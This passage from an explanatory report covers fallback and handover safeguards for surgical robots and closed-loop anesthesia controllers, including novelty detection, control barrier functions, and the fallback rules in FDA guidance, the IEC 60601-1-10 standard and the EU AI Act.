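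In the experiments, however, the researchers only displayed the flag and let the robot continue, so they did not test a handover. When the needle fell at step 8, the flag did not appear until step 30. The researchers suggest that the pad or the instrument hid most of the needle, so the image barely changed. A bad camera angle set off the flag throughout. Moving the pad with the needle already inside also set it off, but moving the pad before the stitch often did not. This was reasonable because the scene then looked like another starting position, and the robot adapted to it.

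These results are more favorable than those a single operation would give, because the researchers combined eight to 27 runs of each scenario and used the highest uncertainty among them, while a patient has only one run. The networks can also disagree when nothing is unfamiliar. If one network's path goes left around an obstacle and another's goes right, both may be correct, but the situation could still be flagged. Averaging the two paths could even lead straight into the obstacle.

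The second safeguard is a control barrier function, a formula that limits speed near the edge of a permitted region. Here the region is an ellipsoid around the stitch:

h = 1 − (x²/a² + y²/b² + z²/c²)

The needle tip is x, y and z away from the center, and a, b and c are the ellipsoid's half-lengths. At the center h is 1, and at the surface it is 0. The controller then enforces

outward speed ≤ α × h

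for a constant α. Suppose the region is a sphere with a radius of 10 mm and α is 10 mm per second. When the tip is 8 mm from the center, h is 0.36, so it can move outward at no more than 3.6 mm per second. If the networks command 5, the controller reduces it to 3.6. At the surface the limit is zero. The purpose is to stop the robot from pulling the needle sideways through the tissue.

This rule applies whether or not the training data included a similar case, but someone has to draw the region in the right place, and the robot can still make a harmful movement inside it. The robot also has to follow the corrected speed quickly and accurately, which slack in its cables can prevent. Empleo and colleagues applied the rule only to a recorded movement because their simulator could not run the control loop faster than once a second, while the real robot accepts commands at least 100 times a second.

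### Checking what the camera sees next

Signals based on disagreement can miss a problem if the networks all propose the same movement and the instrument then does something else. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, check the result of the movement instead. Their detector uses a world model, a network that learns how a scene normally changes in response to actions, and they trained it only on successful demonstrations.

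For each short stretch of video, the detector takes four images and the four commands the robot then received, and compares the next image with those that normally follow such a sequence. Like a normalizing flow, the model transforms that next image into a point under a standard bell curve, and the point's squared distance from the center is the novelty score. A needle that slips out of the gripper gives a high score even if each image looks ordinary on its own.

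The threshold comes from conformal prediction, using 19 successful robot runs per task as reference cases. It is the highest score in any of these runs, which corresponds to an accepted false-alarm rate of 5%.

The detector was tested on four tasks. Picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post were done in simulation, while pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube were done with a real robot and synthetic tissue. The test included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. One camera was on the robot's wrist, and the other had a fixed view of the scene.

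| | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| All failures detected | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| Failures that arose naturally (90) | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Failures that the researchers induced (230) | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| False alarms in successful runs | 2.5% | 0% |

The natural failures are probably the better guide to how the detector would perform in practice, and it missed about one in eight of them even with the wrist camera. Relying on a wrist camera may also be a problem in keyhole surgery, where the surgeon usually sees the scene through a separate camera that doesn't follow one instrument as closely.

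A false-alarm rate of 2.5% per run adds up over a whole operation. Kiyasseh and colleagues report that joining the bladder to the urethra after prostate surgery takes an average of 24 stitches. If each stitch counted as one run and the alarms were independent, about 46% of these operations would have at least one false alarm.

With the wrist camera, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The detector caught all 20 dropped needles, with a mean delay of 0.44 seconds, but caught only 12 with the fixed camera. Detection took longest, 3.4 seconds, when the object started in an unusual place.

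Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the Utah signal with three networks instead of five, which detected 32.2% of the failures. The comparison puts the Utah signal at a disadvantage because an alarm counted only if it came after the failure had begun, whereas the Utah team designed their signal to predict a failure from the first movement. The Utah signal could be used to decide whether the robot should attempt the task, and the world model to monitor the robot once it starts.

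### Handing over with a needle in the tissue

None of the three robot studies involved patients or measured how well a surgeon takes over at short notice. The Utah team recorded whether the person finished the task and plans to study handovers in both directions, including when people feel confident enough to return control to the robot. Huang and colleagues leave recovery after an alarm to future work.

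The robot should stop before it hands over control, because otherwise the instrument keeps moving while the surgeon prepares to take over. Suppose an instrument moves at 5 mm per second. If the system takes about one second to detect an unfamiliar situation, the instrument travels about 5 mm before the alarm. If the surgeon then needs three seconds to understand the scene and take the controls, the instrument travels another 15 mm unless it stops by itself. The hand controls may also be at a different angle from the instrument, in which case the system has to align them before the surgeon can steer.

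How quickly the surgeon can respond depends on what they were doing before. If the surgeon decides when to intervene, they have to watch constantly and guess the robot's next movement, which Thompson and colleagues describe as a large burden. If the robot requests help, the surgeon can do something else until then but will not have seen how the problem developed. A replay of the last few seconds and a message such as "tissue not moving as expected" might help. In the two-arm trials, the person was already working on the same tissue and knew the situation, but a request meant they suddenly had to steer two arms.

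Unnecessary requests also have a cost, because they may take the surgeon away from another patient or robot. The Utah team therefore add up

missed failures + q × unnecessary requests

where q is the chance that an unnecessary request causes a failure elsewhere. In the 40 trials, the position signal missed two failures and made four unnecessary requests. Using either signal missed one and made nine. The totals are 2 + 4q and 1 + 9q, which are equal when q is 20%. The more cautious rule is therefore better unless at least one unnecessary request in five causes a failure somewhere else. This leaves out the surgeon's time, and it assumes that the surgeon always completes the task.

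Stopping was easy in these experiments. The chicken and beef did not bleed or breathe, the suturing took place in a simulator, and Huang and colleagues imitated blood by drawing droplets over the camera image. A robot operating on a patient can't simply freeze. If it holds a needle rigidly while the tissue moves with each breath, the needle can tear the hole wider. If it lets go, it may lose the needle, or the point may swing into something else. Pulling the needle straight out can tear the tissue, because the needle is curved. Other instruments need different rules. Opening a clamp on a bleeding vessel would be dangerous, while a camera can usually stay where it is.

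Designers therefore have to define a safe pause for each step of the task. Before the needle enters the tissue, the robot can stop or back away at little risk, so this is the best time to check the grip, the camera view and how much the networks disagree. Once the needle is inside, the robot might reasonably pause by keeping hold of it, gently following the tissue's movement and waiting for the surgeon. The permitted region would then have to move with the tissue. Empleo and colleagues suggest that real-time computer vision could align the region with the patient, and that the speed limit could stay active while the surgeon steers, which would give some protection during the first seconds after a handover.

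## What do device standards and laws require of a fallback?

Designers of surgical robots are still working out how a robot can pause safely, but there has been an international standard since 2007 for physiologic closed-loop controllers, machines that adjust a patient's treatment automatically. In these machines, a sensor measures something about the patient, an algorithm compares the reading with a target, and a pump or valve changes the treatment. A sepsis monitor can abstain by displaying nothing, but a drug pump that loses its sensor still has to run at some rate, even if that rate is zero, so its designers must choose a fallback in advance.

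### What an anesthesia controller does without its signal

One such machine delivers propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious during surgery or sedated in intensive care. Sensors on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor turns the recording into the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100. A fully awake person scores near 100, and a common target is between 40 and 60.

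Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, tested two controllers on patients in Ghent who stayed sedated for about six hours after heart surgery. Both controllers use a curve that links BIS to C, the estimated concentration of propofol in the brain in micrograms per milliliter. With the values for an average patient, the curve is approximately

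BIS = 100 − 100 × C³ / (C³ + 2.5³)

On the average curve, a concentration of 2.5 gives a BIS of 50, while 2 gives 66 and 3 gives 37, both outside the target. One controller keeps this curve and corrects the dose as readings come in, and the other refits the curve to each patient.

Real patients' readings can be far from the average curve. The median propofol concentration was 1.8 with both controllers. The curve predicts a BIS of 73 at that concentration, but the median measured BIS was 42 with one controller and 43 with the other, probably partly because the patients were also receiving a strong painkiller that strengthens propofol's effect.

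The monitor also rates the quality of its own signal. If the rating falls below 50%, the Ghent system goes through these steps:

1. The controller stops using the BIS readings.
2. The pump holds the propofol concentration at its most recent value.
3. An alarm calls the nurse.
4. Automatic control resumes once accurate readings return.

Holding the last concentration keeps any correction the controller has made for this patient, which returning to a standard dose would discard. But the held dose can become wrong if the patient's needs change while the signal is missing. The system also caps the concentration at 15, about eight times the median, which would stop a runaway infusion but not a dose twice what the patient needs. If the controller's doses begin to swing up and down, another alarm sounds and the nurse can take over.

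Automatic control was active for 93% of the time with the average-curve controller and 99% with the other, leaving roughly 24 minutes and 4 minutes without it per patient. The difference was not statistically significant, with only 14 and 10 patients. Neckebroek and colleagues don't report the number of separate interruptions. They also excluded anyone over 75 and anyone with a previous stroke, severe kidney failure or a weak heart, which removed many of the unfamiliar patients before the machine started.

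### Hold the dose or raise it?

*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese controller for surgery that gradually raises the propofol target while the BIS signal is unreliable. The controller never lets the target fall below 1.4 micrograms per milliliter, or 1.0 for patients aged 80 or over.

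The designers' priority was to prevent patients from waking during surgery. Raising the dose makes that less likely but can also lower blood pressure, so this fallback depends on the anesthesiologist who watches throughout. The minimum dose also had a drawback, since propofol couldn't be reduced further in one patient whose BIS was often below the target range. Holding the dose is easier to justify in intensive care, where a sedated patient isn't undergoing an operation.

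In a randomized trial with 120 patients, the Japanese system kept sedation adequate for 96% of the operation, compared with 90% when anesthesiologists adjusted the drugs themselves. But in both groups, a BIS outside the target range counted as inadequate sedation only when the signal was reliable. When the signal was unreliable, sedation counted as adequate unless the anesthesiologist judged it inadequate from signs such as movement or blood pressure. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well the fallback worked, and Nagata and colleagues don't report how often the system used it. The system has since come into use, and a later trial, *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, used the same machine to anesthetize its patients.

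Brief disturbances need not trigger a fallback. The controller in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* reads the BIS every five seconds but adjusts the dose according to a three-minute average. If one of the 36 readings is 90 instead of 50, the average rises only to 51. Averaging also slows the response to a real change. If the BIS jumps from 50 to 80 one minute before the controller calculates the average, the average is only 60.

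A controller can also fail when its signal is good. *Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* (Castellanos Peñaranda, Casas Arroyave and colleagues, 2020) followed 93 surgical patients in Colombia whose machine used a different brain-activity index. Staff had to switch off automatic control in about 4% of cases, for reasons the study doesn't report. One patient remembered events during the operation after the intravenous line disconnected. When that happens, the brain signal can correctly show that the patient is waking and the controller can correctly order more propofol, but the drug doesn't reach the patient.

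### What the standard and the FDA expect

The international standard is IEC 60601-1-10, part of the series *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It explicitly covers controllers that use neural networks. It has a clause on fallback modes and others on managing disturbances, verifying the controller and validating the whole system. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the standard requires manufacturers to specify how the device behaves normally and in the worst case, and to limit the treatment it can deliver where necessary.

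The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refers to this standard throughout its guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". In its example, when a sensor disconnects from a device that delivers a drug, the device notifies the user and continues at a preset rate. The screen should show how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, because otherwise the controller could add a full dose to one that a nurse has just given.

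The FDA also recommends that designers allow for the user's reaction time. Suppose a controller gives a drug that raises blood pressure, and the wrong rate would become dangerous within two minutes. If a nurse typically needs four minutes to arrive and reprogram the pump, an alarm alone is not an adequate fallback. The device also needs to switch to a rate that is safe for at least four minutes.

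Two of the recommendations go beyond equipment faults. A device should warn the user if it has delivered treatment at the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. Such a warning might have helped the Colombian patient with the disconnected line. It could also reveal an unfamiliar patient, whose response to the drug the designers did not anticipate. A closed-loop controller has an advantage over a sepsis model here because it can compare the patient's expected and actual responses within minutes.

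The FDA's other recommendation is that the device display present and past doses, with alarms where necessary, because a working controller can hide a problem. If a patient is slowly bleeding, for example, the controller might keep the mean pressure at 70 mmHg by giving more and more of a drug, and the ordinary pressure alarm would never sound.

On testing, the FDA recommends that manufacturers:

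- check every fallback mode and confirm that users can carry out the tasks it leaves to them
- simulate sensor dropouts, pump failures and changes in other treatments, on computer models of patients or with the real device connected to such a model
- record how users respond to faults and fallbacks during any clinical studies
- look for automation bias and complacency in tests with users, and let trainees experience failures in practice sessions

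The device should also log each switch into a fallback mode, and its instructions should explain what triggers the switch and what the user must do. The Ghent and Japanese trials would have been more informative if their published results had included such logs.

### How much of this is binding?

The FDA's guidance is only a recommendation, so manufacturers can use another approach, such as a different validation test, if it satisfies the law. US regulations do require them to control, verify and validate their designs. Since February 2026, the regulations have done this by incorporating ISO 13485, an international quality standard.

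The IEC standard is voluntary too. The IEC publishes its standards as recommendations, and the word "shall" in this one marks what a manufacturer must do to claim compliance. The European edition, *SIST EN 60601-1-10:2008* (2008), describes following the standard as "one means of conformity" under the European Union's earlier device directive. The Johner Institute notes that the EU has not yet given it the equivalent status under the current Medical Device Regulation.

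That regulation is binding, and it requires manufacturers of devices that contain software to take appropriate measures to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. It also puts closed-loop systems whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines a patient's treatment into class III, its highest risk class. The Johner Institute considers this rule too broad because, read literally, it could cover many ventilators and dialysis machines.

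None of these texts explicitly requires a device to detect unfamiliar patients. Connecting a two-year-old to a controller designed for adults is not a fault in the way that a broken sensor is. The FDA guidance mainly recommends defining the intended patients beforehand, studying how much they vary, and testing the device at the extremes of that range. It also recommends entrance criteria, meaning information the controller must have about a patient before it starts. A novelty score could be one of these criteria, but so could a simple check of age and weight. The guidance deliberately limits its specific advice on machine learning to describing the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients. It asks developers to discuss the design and testing of such algorithms with the agency.

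### Which hospital alerts escape review?

Software that only advises or alerts can be exempt from these rules if the law doesn't count it as a medical device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

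A reminder to repeat a lactate test, displayed with the last result and the relevant guideline, fits the exemption well. The Hypotension Prediction Index doesn't qualify because it analyzes the arterial pressure trace. A sepsis score from a neural network is harder to classify because it may use only patient records, but a nurse can't easily review how the network turned 52 numbers into 17%. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA treated software that alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its policy for some software that gives a single recommendation.

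Oversight has been looser in practice than the 2022 guidance suggests. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model although the FDA had not cleared it. The FDA has also generally not reviewed models that hospitals build for their own patients, as UC San Diego did with COMPOSER. Regulators would not normally check what nurses at such a hospital see when the model labels a case indeterminate.

European law treats more of this software as medical devices because the Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to predict disease. But the regulation lets a hospital make and use its own device without outside certification if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

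### The FDA's draft for AI software

For AI software that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025. The 67-page document covers a product from design through use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The agency had received 48 submissions when the comment period closed in April 2025 (Medmarc, *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*). It put the final version on its "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, which is for documents it will publish "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). That fiscal year ended in September, and no final version appears to have come out by late 2026.

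The draft recommends that developers report test results with confidence intervals and for subgroups of patients, and that the labeling describe the model's known limits, such as kinds of patients who were rare in the training data. Neither gives staff a warning at the bedside. A confidence interval around an AUROC describes the model's average performance, so staff can't use it to judge whether an individual score is reliable. A label that mentions a lack of children in the training data helps only if staff remember it when they treat a child.

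According to *AI as health care*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects developers to carry out "robust post-market performance monitoring" to find problems such as drift, a gradual change in the data or in performance. Weekly control charts and moving windows would fit this recommendation, but they don't identify any particular patient as unfamiliar.

Even if finalized, the FDA's draft guidance would not bind developers by itself, although the FDA can require monitoring as a condition of approving a particular device. The draft leaves open how a developer manages a known limit of its model, so detecting unfamiliar patients is one option.

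### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess, which covers most commercial software for predicting sepsis or low blood pressure. A model that a hospital builds for its own use probably falls outside this category, because it needs no outside assessment.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. Stopping a sepsis monitor can mean turning off its alerts, as Michigan did. A closed-loop pump needs a designed fallback because cutting the power may not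 be safe.

The article requires that staff can notice anomalies, but it doesn't specify how. A novelty score for each patient, a chart of the weekly alert rate or a display of missing measurements could help. Relying on trained doctors to spot bad advice for themselves, as a developer might propose, may not be enough, since the physicians in Festor and colleagues' mannequin experiment did not catch every unsafe dose.

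Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Developers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fail-safe plan is one way to meet the requirement.

The act comes closest to describing abstention in its preamble, which explains the articles but is not itself binding. The preamble gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. COMPOSER's conformal test would fit that description, with the stored reference cases as the boundary, and so would a rule that a model gives no score to anyone under 18.

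High-risk AI in medical devices and other products that already have their own EU safety rules must meet these requirements from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law that postponed them came into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education must comply from December 2, 2027.

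The requirements could change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. If lawmakers adopt that proposal, what Articles 14 and 15 require of a hospital monitor in practice may depend on how much of them the revised device rules include.
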